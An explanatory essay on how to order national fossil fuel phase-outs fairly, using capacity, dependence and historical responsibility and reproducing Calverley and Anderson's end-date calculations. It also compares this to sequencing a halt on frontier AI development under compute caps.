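# Who should stop first? Fair sequencing in fossil fuel phase-outs and in limits on frontier AI

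## What does it mean to decide who stops first?

Sequencing means setting the order in which the producers of something harmful must stop or cut back, and the date for each. Canada and Oman, for example, both produce oil and have similar income per head, but in 2016 oil supplied a negligible share of Canada's public revenue and more than 70% of Oman's (Muttitt and Kartha 2020, *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction*). If the world has to burn less oil, which of the two should close its wells first?

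Greg Muttitt and Sivan Kartha, who study energy and climate policy, argue that Canada can phase out fossil fuels faster than Oman. Their argument distinguishes a producer's capacity from its dependence, which talk of "rich countries" tends to blur. Capacity is a producer's wealth and institutional means to absorb the cost of stopping. Dependence is the share of its income, jobs, exports or public revenue that comes from the product. Canada and Oman have similar incomes, the usual measure of capacity, but Canada's economy is far more diversified and so depends much less on fossil fuels.

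Jobs outside the oil and gas industry can also depend on it. Muttitt and Kartha report that the industry employs about 3% of Algeria's workforce but provides 34% of government revenue, which in effect pays the salaries of another 1.7 million people, or 14% of the workforce. Public employees such as teachers therefore have a stake in when production ends.

### Limits on production and the carbon budget

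Most climate policy limits the use of fossil fuels. Governments count the emissions released on their own territory, so when another country burns oil exported by Canada, most of the emissions appear in that country's accounts. A production limit instead applies where the fuel is extracted. A phase-out is a planned decline in production to zero or near zero. Supporters of production limits generally want them alongside limits on use, and Muttitt and Kartha present their proposals this way.

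The case for choosing among producers starts from the carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given warming. For January 2020, Muttitt and Kartha gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, but only 340 billion tonnes for a 66% chance. The world has since used much of it. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a yearly tally by an international group of scientists, put the remainder for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. Fossil fuels and land use emit 43.3 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate it would last less than four years.

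Governments' extraction plans exceed any such budget. Production Gap's *2025 Report* (2025), which adds up the plans of the main producing countries, found that they would yield more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as a path to 1.5°C allows. Planned coal output was 500% above the median path, gas 92% and oil 31%. Some of these plans cannot go ahead if the target is to be met, but a global target does not determine which countries must give theirs up. Muttitt and Kartha (2020), in *Countries need to phase out fossil fuels*, complain that governments too often use the global figure as an excuse to leave the cuts to others.

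A rough calculation in their longer paper shows how little room there is to choose. They divided the world into members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and everyone else. The fuel that OECD countries extracted each year released 9.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the fuel from the rest released 25.3 billion. If extraction falls to zero in a straight line, total emissions are half the starting annual rate multiplied by the number of years. An OECD phase-out over five years releases 9.2 × 5 ÷ 2, or 23 billion tonnes, and a phase-out over 25 years elsewhere releases 25.3 × 25 ÷ 2, or about 316 billion. Together they release roughly 340 billion tonnes, before counting cement or deforestation. That was the entire 2020 budget for a 66% chance, and it is more than double what remains now.

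By the same arithmetic, each year added to the slower schedule adds about 12.7 billion tonnes of emissions, so an overnight end to extraction in the OECD would give the other countries less than two extra years. (This grouping of countries is crude, since the second group includes China, Russia and the wealthy Gulf states as well as Chad.) Going first is a real concession by rich producers, but it would not make a leisurely schedule possible elsewhere. Muttitt and Kartha note that the more urgent the climate problem becomes, the smaller the budget left for dealing with fairness. A larger budget would mean accepting a higher chance of missing the target, or betting on removing carbon dioxide from the air later.

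Warming can be called a cumulative hazard, a harm that grows with the total everyone produces. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Canadian oil does the same damage as a tonne from Omani oil, so an earlier stopping date for one producer can in principle balance a later one for another. Sequencing, as climate negotiators understand it, relies on this.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The legal language for treating countries differently dates from 1992, when governments agreed in the UN climate convention to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. Under this principle, all states must act, but richer and more responsible states must do more, and sooner. The Rio Declaration, also adopted in 1992, based the principle on the pressure that rich societies put on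 the global environment and on the technology and money they have. The first ground is now usually called historical responsibility, meaning a producer's past contribution to the harm, used as a reason to ask more of it. The second ground, technology and money, is capacity.

Negotiators developed both grounds with emissions in mind, and Muttitt and Kartha argue that they do not apply neatly to extraction. They compare Chad, which had been producing oil for about fifteen years, with Mozambique, which was only starting. Historical responsibility implies that Chad should stop sooner, but oil paid for a quarter of Chad's public budget, so stopping would hurt Chad more. It is also unclear who is responsible for past extraction, because foreign companies and customers often took much of the benefit. Proposals about production therefore give more weight to dependence on extraction than arguments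 about emissions usually do.

A simpler rule would cut every producer's output by the same percentage each year. This is a form of grandfathering, which shares out future entitlements in proportion to present or past use. It is easy to calculate, but it keeps the largest producers the largest throughout the phase-out. Differentiated responsibility is largely an attempt to avoid that result.

Thirty countries of the global South are developing a binding treaty to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas, manage a fair decline of existing production and fund it, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, a campaign statement of November 2026. The campaign wants countries with capacity and historical responsibility to move fastest. Its *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?* proposes different time frames for different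 countries, which would make the order in which countries stop a matter of treaty law.

### Frontier AI and the proposal to halt it

A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, though what would be stopped is harder to describe than an oil well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by having computers process very large amounts of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an imperfect guide to how capable a system will be, since better methods get more out of the same computing, but inspectors can estimate it from the hardware and the running time.

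Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt this work before it leads to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. A halt here means that developers stop building more capable systems, but people can still use existing ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that advocates a halt, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft claims that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, so no state gains from building one. But it adds that AI also brings benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to continue that only an agreement could remove.

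That argument depends mostly on the prediction of catastrophe, which the *Summary* asserts without defending. People who think the risk is small, or that developers can manage it as they go, will see little reason to halt anything. Others may accept a halt for a more modest purpose that MIRI also names, which is to gain time to strengthen international coordination, protect critical infrastructure and learn how to design very capable systems safely. A halt for that purpose could be temporary, whereas a fossil fuel phase-out is meant to be permanent.

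The main tool for limiting frontier AI is usually a compute cap, a legal ceiling on training compute or on the computing hardware that one actor may assemble. MIRI proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to monitor runs above 10^22. The proposed ceiling would be a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP that developers had already exceeded in training about 30 models by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

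Much AI work would continue under such a cap. The draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. In MIRI's summary, none of the draft's fifteen articles requires the withdrawal of models already in use. A company that had trained a model at 10^25 FLOP before the agreement could apparently keep selling it. The company might also be able to keep adapting the model, because post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model, could continue under supervision below a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

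If MIRI is right about the danger, superintelligence is a threshold hazard, meaning that a single producer could cause the harm by crossing a line, whatever the others do. When a poor country gets ten extra years to produce oil, it uses up part of a shared carbon budget, and other countries can compensate by stopping sooner. They could not compensate if a country given ten extra years of unrestricted AI development crossed the line, which it might do alone. How far this rules out giving countries different stopping dates depends on how close to the line the country with the later date starts and what it is allowed to do in the meantime.

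### Order, payment and final position

At the COP28 climate conference in Dubai, governments agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative complained that three conferences later, governments had still not decided "how, by when or with what money". Negotiators often discuss dates and money together, as this complaint does, but deciding one does not settle the other.

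*Overcoming Oil Dependance* (2024), by Publish What You Pay, a civil society network that campaigns on oil, gas and mining, proposes that countries that depend less on oil and gas should phase them out faster, and that richer countries should provide support where others need it. Muttitt and Kartha's principles also separate the pace of cuts from the responsibility for costs, assigning the fastest cuts to the places where stopping does least social harm and the costs to those best able to bear them.

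The two tests pick out different countries. Oman, with an income per head like Canada's, would have a good claim to more time but a weak claim to foreign aid. When Mozambique began extraction, it had little oil and gas revenue to lose, so it could fairly be asked to leave the fuel in the ground, and it was poor enough to ask for help in return. Money is also a poor substitute for time, because new industries and institutions take years to build even with funding. Muttitt and Kartha note that the major oil producers have not generally diversified faster when they had more revenue to spend on it.

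A further question is who is ahead once everyone has stopped. It seldom comes up in debates about oil because a complete phase-out leaves every producer, whether Canada or Oman, extracting nothing. Canada may well be more comfortable than Oman at that point, but it has no remaining advantage in oil.

A halt in AI would end differently, because it stops new development but leaves existing models in place. Suppose one country has several models trained above 10^25 FLOP, its neighbour has none, and both accept a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on new training runs on the same day. The first country keeps its models and whatever commercial and military use it can make of them, while the second may not train their equal. If the halt is later lifted, the first resumes with a lead. The result resembles grandfathering, even though the agreement allocates nothing according to past use.

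Compensation could narrow the gap. The usual proposal is benefit sharing, which gives states access to AI systems, computing power or income from AI, often in return for accepting limits. It is the nearest equivalent in AI to the transition money that poorer oil producers ask for. But using another country's model under licence does not give a state the ability to build one, and the owner may be able to withdraw access.

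Applying the reasoning about oil to AI raises two puzzles. One is that the states and firms at the frontier are already rich. MIRI judges that the United States and China are ahead of all other countries by a substantial margin, and frames its draft as an agreement between those two that others would join later. The rule that wealthy, less dependent countries stop first was meant to distinguish countries like Canada from countries like Oman. In AI, it may apply to the only producers with much to stop, and give little guidance on which of them should stop first. China is also hard to classify under the rule, because it has enormous total resources but a much lower income per head than the United States.

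The other puzzle concerns the latecomers, the states and firms behind the frontier that might try to catch up. If the leaders stop and the latecomers do not, the latecomers close the gap and, on MIRI's view of the danger, bring the risk back. If everyone stops together, the latecomers stay behind for as long as the halt lasts. A late deadline is a concession to an oil producer, but a country that must stop AI development before it has caught up may reasonably suspect that the limit is there to keep the leaders ahead.

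## Why should rich, diversified fossil fuel producers stop before poorer ones?

Muttitt and Kartha examine three ways of deciding who may extract the fossil fuels that the carbon budget still allows. Governments could leave the choice to the market, favour the countries with the greatest need for development, or share out the effort of stopping. Muttitt and Kartha reject each as it stands but draw on all three for their own rule, under which Canada would stop before Oman.

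### Leaving it to the market

If production is left to the market, the cheapest fuel is extracted first and governments avoid a difficult negotiation. This has some appeal on grounds of fairness, because the poorest households spend the largest share of their income on energy and gain most from low prices. But the price of coal does not include the cost of retraining miners and investing in their towns after a pit closes, so market competition may close the mines whose loss does the most harm. Muttitt and Kartha also object that this approach means giving up limits on supply, which they regard as a necessary part of climate policy.

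The market may also favour producers that are already rich. Kartha, Caney and colleagues (2018), in *Whose carbon is burnable?*, cite a model of the cheapest way to stay within 2°C of warming. In that model, the United States could extract 94% of its remaining oil reserves, but Central and South America only 61%.

Supporters of the market approach usually answer that governments can compensate the losers separately. Kartha and colleagues reply that a poor country would then have to stop extracting and wait for money that might never arrive. They would instead start by giving the poor country the right to a slower decline, and it could agree to phase out somewhat faster if donors offered enough in return.

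### Development need

In *Climate change, equity, and stranded assets* (Oxfam America, 2016), the political philosopher Simon Caney starts from the claim that a fair climate policy must allow the poor to develop. Fossil fuels can provide energy at home and income from exports, so on his argument the least advantaged countries have a special claim to extract whatever the world can still safely burn.

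Caney then narrows the claim. A country with good solar, hydroelectric or geothermal resources does not need coal to light its homes, so most of the argument rests on export income. Other exports might provide that income, and so might payment for leaving the fuel in the ground. He concludes that a poor country with reserves has a claim either to extract them or to receive suitable compensation, and that any right to extract must be temporary. If two countries are equally poor but one has gas and the other coal, he suggests it might be best for the first to extract and the second to accept compensation, because gas does less damage to the climate.

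Muttitt and Kartha have practical objections to this approach. Tanzania is poor enough to rank high on any list based on need, but most of its gas would be worth extracting only at an oil price above $125 a barrel. Extraction projects commonly run for 30 or 40 years, much longer than the budget for 1.5°C allows. Muttitt and Kartha also discuss an observation by James Morrissey of Oxfam America that the reserves of the least developed countries roughly match that budget. Extracting those reserves would fit the budget only if every other country stopped immediately, including Gabon, Ecuador, Mongolia and Iran.

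Caney considers who should benefit from the remaining fuel, which gives a poor country a claim even if it has never produced any. Muttitt and Kartha disagree partly because they consider who would suffer most from stopping, and a country that has not started producing has much less to lose.

### The five principles

Sharing the effort of stopping comes closest to what Muttitt and Kartha want, but its usual measures, wealth and past responsibility, do not show how much an economy relies on extraction. They therefore propose five principles:

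1. Reduce extraction worldwide fast enough to keep warming within 1.5°C.
2. Provide a just transition for workers and communities, which means decent new jobs, retraining, protection of incomes and a say in the process.
3. Reduce extraction in line with environmental justice, giving priority to places where local people suffer the harm and see little of the benefit.
4. Reduce extraction fastest where the social costs of doing so are lowest.
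5. Share the costs of the transition according to ability to pay.

The first principle takes precedence over concerns about the speed of change. Muttitt and Kartha acknowledge that a fast phase-out hurts people, and that these people are easier to picture than the victims of warming, since one could in principle list every mine worker by name. But warming threatens far more people and could do irreversible damage. Muttitt and Kartha cite a warning from the UN's climate science panel that unchecked climate change has a one-in-five chance of cutting yields of wheat, maize, rice and soya by more than half by 2100. Job losses are more familiar, and governments know more about how to manage them. Fairness should therefore affect how the transition happens and who pays for it, but not its global pace.

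Choosing a temperature limit is a judgement about risk, and someone who accepts a higher limit could allow every producer more time. The case for Canada stopping before Oman would remain, because it rests on a comparison of the two countries, not on the size of the carbon budget.

The third principle can conflict with the fourth. Nigeria relies heavily on oil, which is a reason to give it more time, but pollution and gas flaring in the Niger Delta have chronically damaged people's health. Muttitt and Kartha argue that where extraction violates human rights, governments must reform it or stop it immediately. A country with a late national deadline could therefore still have to close some fields early.

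The fourth principle determines the order in which countries should stop, and has two parts, low dependence and high capacity. Kartha and colleagues define capacity broadly to include wealth from sources other than fossil fuels, access to other forms of energy, and institutions that can plan ahead. The table below applies the fourth and fifth principles to some of the countries discussed so far.

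| Type of producer | Example | Pace | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity, low dependence | Canada | Fastest | Pays its own costs and helps others |
| High capacity, high dependence | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | Slower | No claim to outside support |
| Low capacity, low dependence | Mozambique, before any large gas income | Faster than poor, dependent producers | Some claim to support |
| Low capacity, high dependence | Chad | Slowest | Strong claim to support |

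Muttitt and Kartha consider the two middle rows more controversial than the others. The people of Saudi Arabia would go through a profound change, regardless of their government's obstruction of climate talks. Even the slowest group should begin now, because starting later would require a steeper and more painful decline.

### Coal mining in Germany and China

Muttitt and Kartha use coal to show how much dependence can differ. Germany had about 15,000 coal miners, or 0.03% of its workforce, while China had 5.2 million, or 0.6%. If each country could move the same share of its workforce into other jobs every year, China would need twenty times as long as Germany to move all its miners. China had almost 350 times as many miners, but also a much larger economy in which they could find work.

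Germany has more capacity than China to support its coal miners through a phase-out. German coal miners earned about $900 million a year, or 0.03% of the country's GDP, while Chinese miners earned about $50 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. If the cost of retraining and income support is proportional to wages, it would be about sixteen times larger relative to GDP in China than in Germany. Germany also has a wider range of other employers and a more developed welfare system.

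The factor of twenty measures relative difficulty and would not work as a timetable. It would give China a century to close its mines if Germany took five years, and Germany only 15 months if China took 25 years. Assuming that both countries can move the same share of their workers each year is also a simplification, since a country with better welfare and retraining could probably move more. Germany's figure is low partly because the country had already spent decades moving away from coal mining.

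Mining accounts for a far larger share of jobs in Lusatia in Germany and Shanxi in China than in either country as a whole, so national percentages understate how much such regions depend on it. Muttitt and Kartha still think the national comparison is the right one, because national governments should help their mining regions.

### Who is responsible for past extraction?

Historical responsibility might seem a more direct reason for rich producers to stop first. Kartha and colleagues describe an "extractor pays" principle, modelled on "polluter pays". Under this principle, because the world can safely extract only a limited amount of fossil fuel, those who have already extracted a large part of it should do more to help everyone stop.

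Kartha and colleagues argue that many people still enjoy wealth from past extraction and should accept some of the costs along with it, despite the common objection that people alive today did not dig the coal of the nineteenth century. Another objection is that earlier producers could not have known what it would do to the climate, but they reply that more than half of all fossil fuel extraction took place in roughly the three decades before they wrote, when ignorance was no longer an excuse.

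These replies work fairly well against a long-established industrial producer such as the United Kingdom. They are less useful for comparing Chad with Mozambique, the newer producer. Caney distinguishes between responsibility for extracting fuel and responsibility for benefiting from it. Chad has extracted more, so it has the weaker claim to continue if responsibility is based on extraction. If it is based on benefit, the answer depends on how much of the money stayed in Chad.

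That can be hard to establish, since much of the benefit of extraction often went abroad. Muttitt and Kartha add that some governments turned to extraction under economic programmes required by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and that elsewhere corrupt elites worked with foreign companies to take the profits. Caney and his co-authors also suggest that responsibility might begin only above a decent standard of living. On that view, Chad may bear no responsibility for its oil production, and the principle would give no reason for Chad to stop before Mozambique.

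Muttitt and Kartha would still ask Mozambique not to develop its gas. The climate case against a new field is stronger now than it was when Chad began extracting. They use past responsibility only to distinguish a country that restricts its extraction from one that continues and benefits from the restraint of others.

*Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out* (Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia, 2026) makes a legal version of this argument without the language of blame. It proposes that responsibility should mean a duty to lead, so states that have already had their share of the world's fuel should lead in limiting production and in deciding how to allocate the rest. It proposes measuring a state's gross benefit from fossil fuels, because what a government does with the revenue is largely its own choice. But it accepts that former colonies with weak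 institutions do not fully control how the money is used.

### Ownership and compensation

An exporting country might answer that the fuel belongs to it. International law recognises the permanent sovereignty of states over their natural resources, a doctrine that newly independent countries used to take control of their economies after colonial rule. When rich states tell a former colony to leave its oil in the ground, its citizens may well see this as an attempt to take that control away again.

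Bouwer and colleagues argue that sovereignty over resources has limits. States must not cause serious environmental harm to others, and they should use their resources for the well-being of their own people. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that licensing fossil fuel exploration may be an internationally wrongful act. It also held that the standard of care required of a state depends on its capabilities. Existing law therefore supports both limiting production and giving different states different duties.

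Bouwer and colleagues hope that legal principles can provide an objective standard of fairness, though they acknowledge there is no consensus on what responsibility or capability means in a fossil fuel phase-out. The law supports the general idea that richer producers should do more, but it does not yet determine the order in which producers should stop.

Caney questions whether a country owns its fossil fuel reserves. Reserves are a matter of geological luck, and some philosophers hold that all of humanity has a share in them. Even if the country does own its oil, that could mean the government, the citizens or a private landholder owns it, which affects who should receive any compensation.

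Whether compensation is due at all is a separate question. In *Decarbonisation and World Poverty*, the political theorist Chris Armstrong raises three objections to the argument that exporters deserve it because they expected to go on selling fuel. First, it is unclear which international authority encouraged that expectation. Second, the loss is hard to calculate, since a payment based on known reserves would favour established producers, and market prices leave out the damage that fossil fuels do. His third and most serious objection is that expectations carry moral weight only if they are compatible with justice. When the law stops a farmer from dumping waste in a river, for example, few people would think the town downstream should compensate him.

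Armstrong still concludes that richer countries have a duty to help poor exporters, because poor people have a right to development, which the loss of oil income can endanger. Poor people in countries without oil have the same right, so a poor exporter has no stronger moral claim to help than an equally poor neighbour. Wealthy exporters have no such claim, although he accepts that a climate agreement may need to pay them to secure their support.

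Muttitt and Kartha's view differs from Caney's in a case like Mozambique, where the IMF projected that gas would supply half of public revenue in the 2030s. On Caney's reasoning, such a country would have a claim to extract the gas or to be compensated for not doing so. Muttitt and Kartha would support the workers already building the gas projects but would not compensate the country for leaving the gas in the ground. They accept that rich countries have obligations to Mozambique, but no greater ones than to other poor countries. Their position is more consistent with a principle based on the cost of stopping. It may also be harder to negotiate, because Mozambique can use the option of developing its gas as leverage that poor countries without reserves lack.

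### When dependence is a choice

Giving dependent producers more time may reward them for failing to diversify. Indonesia reduced oil's share of its exports from 50% in 1970 to about 15% in 2000. Over the same period, Saudi Arabia's share fell only from 95% to 85%, although its government made diversification a priority throughout. If deadlines depended on oil's share of exports, Saudi Arabia would get the later one. A government that wanted to keep drilling would also have a reason to stay dependent.

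Caney discusses a similar problem with measures of development. If two countries had the same opportunities and only one made good use of them, giving more help to the other seems unfair and creates a bad incentive. He proposes considering each country's past opportunities as well as its present position. A country that received large revenues for decades would then have a weaker case for extra time than one whose revenues were small or recent.

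This would make the rule fairer, but it would require difficult judgements about what a government could have done. Muttitt and Kartha report that oil's share of exports has fallen consistently since 1960 in only eight of 35 countries studied. Oil income tends to push up the currency, wages and land prices, which makes other industries less competitive. It also creates powerful groups that benefit from the status quo. The eight successes show that diversification is possible, but their small number suggests that bad policy only partly explains why other countries failed to diversify.

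Muttitt and Kartha treat how much time a country gets separately from how much money it gets, which also limits the reward for staying dependent on fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia would get a slower decline but no outside support. A sudden stop would hurt its nurses and teachers, who did not choose the country's economic policy. Negotiators could also measure dependence at a fixed date in the past, so that a country would gain nothing by staying dependent after that date.

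### Revenue that does not reach the poor

Extra years of extraction may do little for ordinary people if officials or foreign companies keep the proceeds. Bouwer and colleagues point out that contracts affect where the money goes. Under a concession, a private company can hold the rights to the resource and pay royalties or taxes to the state. Much of the income may then leave the country. Under a production-sharing agreement, the state often keeps ownership, but political and economic pressures influence the terms.

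Oil income may also make bad government last longer. Caney cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found that countries with more oil income have been less likely to become democracies. Longer extraction could then strengthen the people who keep the money. But Ross also found exceptions, particularly in Latin America, and no such difference between oil producers and other states from 1960 to 1979.

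Caney replies that people do not lose their claim to resources because their rulers are corrupt. He wants other countries to support reform and to judge each case separately. This upholds people's claim in principle, but it does not ensure that a poor family receives anything from another decade of drilling. He acknowledges that his argument from development requires showing that the benefits would reach people in need.

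This objection applies less to Muttitt and Kartha's argument because it does not assume that extraction is good for a country. They use the example of Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s, where oil paid for Saddam Hussein's wars but also for schools and the best health service in the region. People who rely on such services would suffer if the money stopped suddenly, however badly the government spent the rest. The difficulty for their approach is that oil's share of public revenue includes money that officials steal as well as money that pays for clinics, so it may overstate how much the public would lose.

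### Dependent regions in rich countries

The United States has a diversified economy, but some regions, such as Appalachia, rely heavily on coal mining. An early national deadline would affect miners there much more than most other Americans. Why should they have less time than miners who do similar work in a poorer country?

Muttitt and Kartha apply their principles first between countries and then within them. Under these principles, the United States should stop early because it can afford to, and its government should use national resources to support Appalachia. Appalachia could take longer to phase out extraction than US regions that depend on it less, but it would still have to move faster than similar regions in poorer countries.

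That seems a reasonable division of responsibility, provided the national government does its part. If Washington sets an early phase-out date and provides little help, miners in Appalachia bear a burden meant for the whole country. Kartha and colleagues warn that people who see climate policy as a threat to their livelihoods are a ready audience for politicians who oppose it. Neglecting a few mining regions could therefore delay phase-outs in the countries that are supposed to go first.

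### Why more time does not replace money

A slower decline gives a poor producer more time to build other industries, but not the money to do it. The government has to train workers, invest in infrastructure and support people who lose their jobs while its oil revenue is falling. Countries with little capacity may not be able to borrow or raise taxes to cover the shortfall.

Poorer producers would also get little extra time. Muttitt and Kartha expect that poor, dependent producers would generally have to finish their phase-outs within two or three decades, however quickly rich countries stop. Indonesia, one of the more successful cases, took three decades to partly reduce its reliance on oil exports. Poor producers would have to go further in about the same time or less, and Muttitt and Kartha do not think they can reasonably be expected to do so without help.

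How much donors would have to give depends on what the money is for. Armstrong notes that Nigeria's annual oil revenue alone was almost three times the official development aid to all of sub-Saharan Africa. Replacing the lost income of every poor exporter would therefore cost far more than donors have been willing to give. Muttitt and Kartha think that paying countries for the value of unextracted oil, as Ecuador once proposed for a single field, would be unworkable on a global scale. They would have donors pay for the transition instead.

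Even this more limited support may not arrive, because broken promises of finance have been a persistent problem in climate negotiations. Kartha and colleagues conclude that claims to continue extracting are strongest where a transition would cause severe, unavoidable disruption, or where a country deserves support but does not receive it. If poor producers extract for longer because rich countries have failed to pay, rich countries would have to stop even sooner to keep within the same carbon budget.

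## How is each country's end date worked out?

A treaty that let poorer producers stop later would have to specify how much later. Setting the delay requires an estimate of how much oil and gas the world can still burn, a measure of each country's ability to stop, and a rule for turning differences in ability into years. *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets* (2022), by climate researchers Dan Calverley and Kevin Anderson, provides all three for 88 countries, which produce 99.97% of the world's oil and gas. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, commissioned the study. Calverley and Anderson offer their results as illustrations and do not prescribe a path for any individual country.

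### What is left for oil and gas

Calverley and Anderson's central case is a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. They started with the 2020 budget of 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, then subtracted emissions up to January 2022 and 60 billion tonnes for cement production, which releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel. This left 361 billion tonnes to emit from January 2022 onwards.

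Calverley and Anderson next chose the fastest decline in coal they considered feasible, with developed countries stopping by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. Coal emits the most carbon dioxide per unit of energy, which is a reason to end it early. But developing countries mine 72% of it and burn most of that at home, so a sudden end would leave them short of energy. On the chosen schedule, coal uses 145 billion tonnes of the carbon budget and leaves about 215 billion for oil and gas.

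All the dates for oil and gas depend on this step. The schedule required coal output in developing countries to peak in 2022, and any extra coal that countries mine leaves less for oil and gas.

Oil and gas are easier to trade than coal, so a country that closes its wells can keep importing as long as others produce. Calverley and Anderson could therefore divide up production without also rationing each country's energy use.

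### Ranking the producers

To measure capacity, Calverley and Anderson took each country's GDP per head and removed the share that comes from oil and gas. The remainder is a rough guide to what a country could spend on a transition once its wells have closed. Canada's income of $51,481 per head falls to $46,385, and Oman's falls from $30,654 to $19,619. (These are 2019 figures, adjusted for differences in local prices. The two countries' incomes are less alike here than in Muttitt and Kartha's comparison.)

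Calverley and Anderson considered using oil's share of government revenue, as Muttitt and Kartha had, but could not find the figures for all 88 countries. They also thought the measure depended too much on each country's tax system.

They then divided the ranking into five groups. A visible gap in the ranking, between Israel and Estonia, separates Group 1 from Group 2. The mean for all producers separates Group 2 from Group 3, and the median separates Group 3 from Group 4. Group 5 consists of countries below $7,500 per head, a development threshold borrowed from another climate equity model.

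### Moving the budget from richer to poorer groups

Calverley and Anderson began with grandfathering, in which each group keeps its 2018 share of production. The 215 billion tonnes would then give every group 9.9 years of output at the current rate. They considered this highly unfair, because average income without oil and gas is fourteen times higher in Group 1 than in Group 5. So they moved part of the budget from the two richer groups to the three poorer ones.

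A capacity weighting determines how much each group gives or receives. It compares the group's average income without oil and gas (x) with the average of the five group figures (μ):

weight = |x − μ| ÷ the sum of |x − μ| for all groups on the same side of μ

The average μ is about $21,834. Group 1 is $28,661 above it and Group 2 is $5,919 above it, so their weights are 0.83 and 0.17. Groups 3, 4 and 5 are below it by $4,748, $11,604 and $18,229, which gives weights of 0.14, 0.34 and 0.53. (These add up to slightly more than one because of rounding.)

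The text of the study puts the transfer at 20% of the richer groups' combined budget. Its table for the central case gives 29 billion tonnes, which is closer to 21%. The calculation can be reproduced approximately from the published figures:

1. A year of oil and gas production releases 215 ÷ 9.9, or about 21.7 billion tonnes. Group 1 accounts for 35% of that (7.6 billion) and Group 2 for 30% (6.5 billion).
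2. For each year of production that Group 2 gives up, Group 1 gives up 4.8 years, which is the ratio of their weights. Together that releases 7.6 × 4.8 + 6.5, or about 43 billion tonnes.
3. To reach 29 billion tonnes, Group 2 therefore gives up about 0.7 years and Group 1 about 3.2. Group 1 is left with 6.7 years of production, close to the published 6.6.
4. Group 5 receives 53% of the 29 billion tonnes, or about 15.4 billion. It emits only 2.4 billion tonnes a year, so this adds more than six years to its original 9.9. The published total is 15.9.

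The table shows the results for all five groups. IISD's *Rich Countries Must End Oil and Gas Production by 2034*, a press release about the study, lists the members of each.

| Group and examples | Average income without oil and gas | Share of output | Weight | Years of current production | Cut by 2030 | End date, 50% chance of 1.5°C | End date, 67% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: US, Norway, Canada, UAE | $50,495 | 35% | 0.83 | 6.6 | 74% | 2034 | 2031 |
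| 2: Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kuwait | $27,753 | 30% | 0.17 | 9.3 | 43% | 2039 | 2034 |
| 3: China, Brazil, Oman | $17,086 | 11% | 0.14 | 11.6 | 28% | 2043 | 2037 |
| 4: Iran, Algeria, Indonesia | $10,230 | 13% | 0.34 | 13.5 | 18% | 2045 | 2038 |
| 5: Iraq, Nigeria, Chad | $3,605 | 11% | 0.53 | 15.9 | 14% | 2050 | 2042 |

Even after the transfer, the two richer groups hold just over half of the remaining budget. Group 1, with about 0.9 billion people, keeps roughly 50 billion tonnes, while Group 5, with about 2.5 billion people, gets just under 40 billion. The method reduces the advantage that grandfathering gives to large producers but leaves much of it in place.

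### From a budget to a date

A budget does not determine an end date until someone chooses how fast production falls. A producer with ten years' worth of output could continue at full rate for ten years and then stop overnight, or it could decline in a straight line over twenty. Calverley and Anderson used an S-shaped curve, which starts gently, steepens and then levels off. In its standard form, production after t years is:

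starting production ÷ (1 + e^(k(t − N)))

N is the number of years of current production in the group's budget, and k sets how steep the decline is. Production counts as over in the first year it falls to 5% of the 2018 level or less. On this curve that happens N + 2.94/k years after the start, so a gentler decline gives a later end date for the same total emissions.

They generally used the gentlest slope that the budget allowed, down to a limit of 0.3. For Group 5 in the central case they went down to 0.25, because civil society reviewers strongly preferred a later date for the poorest producers. Under the formula, that change alone makes the end date about two years later. It doesn't give Group 5 any more oil and gas to extract. Production falls faster at first and then tapers off for longer, so part of the group's extra time comes from the shape of the curve.

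An end date alone is therefore a poor guide to emissions. Norway could meet its 2034 deadline and still far exceed its share by leaving most of its cuts to the last two years. If it starts late, its end date has to be earlier to keep it within its share.

A late end date also helps a producer less if demand falls before then. Muttitt and Winkler (2026) expect world demand for oil and coal to peak by 2030 and demand for gas by 2035, even without further policy. A producer allowed to continue until 2050 might therefore spend much of its extra time selling into a shrinking market.

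### What a safer target costs the poorest producers

For a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, the oil and gas budget falls from 215 to 154 billion tonnes. Group 1 would have to finish three years earlier, in 2031, and Group 5 eight years earlier, in 2042. By 2030 the poorest producers would have to cut output by 28%, twice as much as in the central case.

The two groups lose similar shares of their budgets, 27% for Group 1 and 30% for Group 5. But losing eight years of preparation is serious for a country like Chad, which has few other sources of income to build up. The gap between the first and last end dates also shrinks, from sixteen years to eleven. Calverley and Anderson could have widened it again only by closing Group 1's wells almost immediately, which they considered infeasible.

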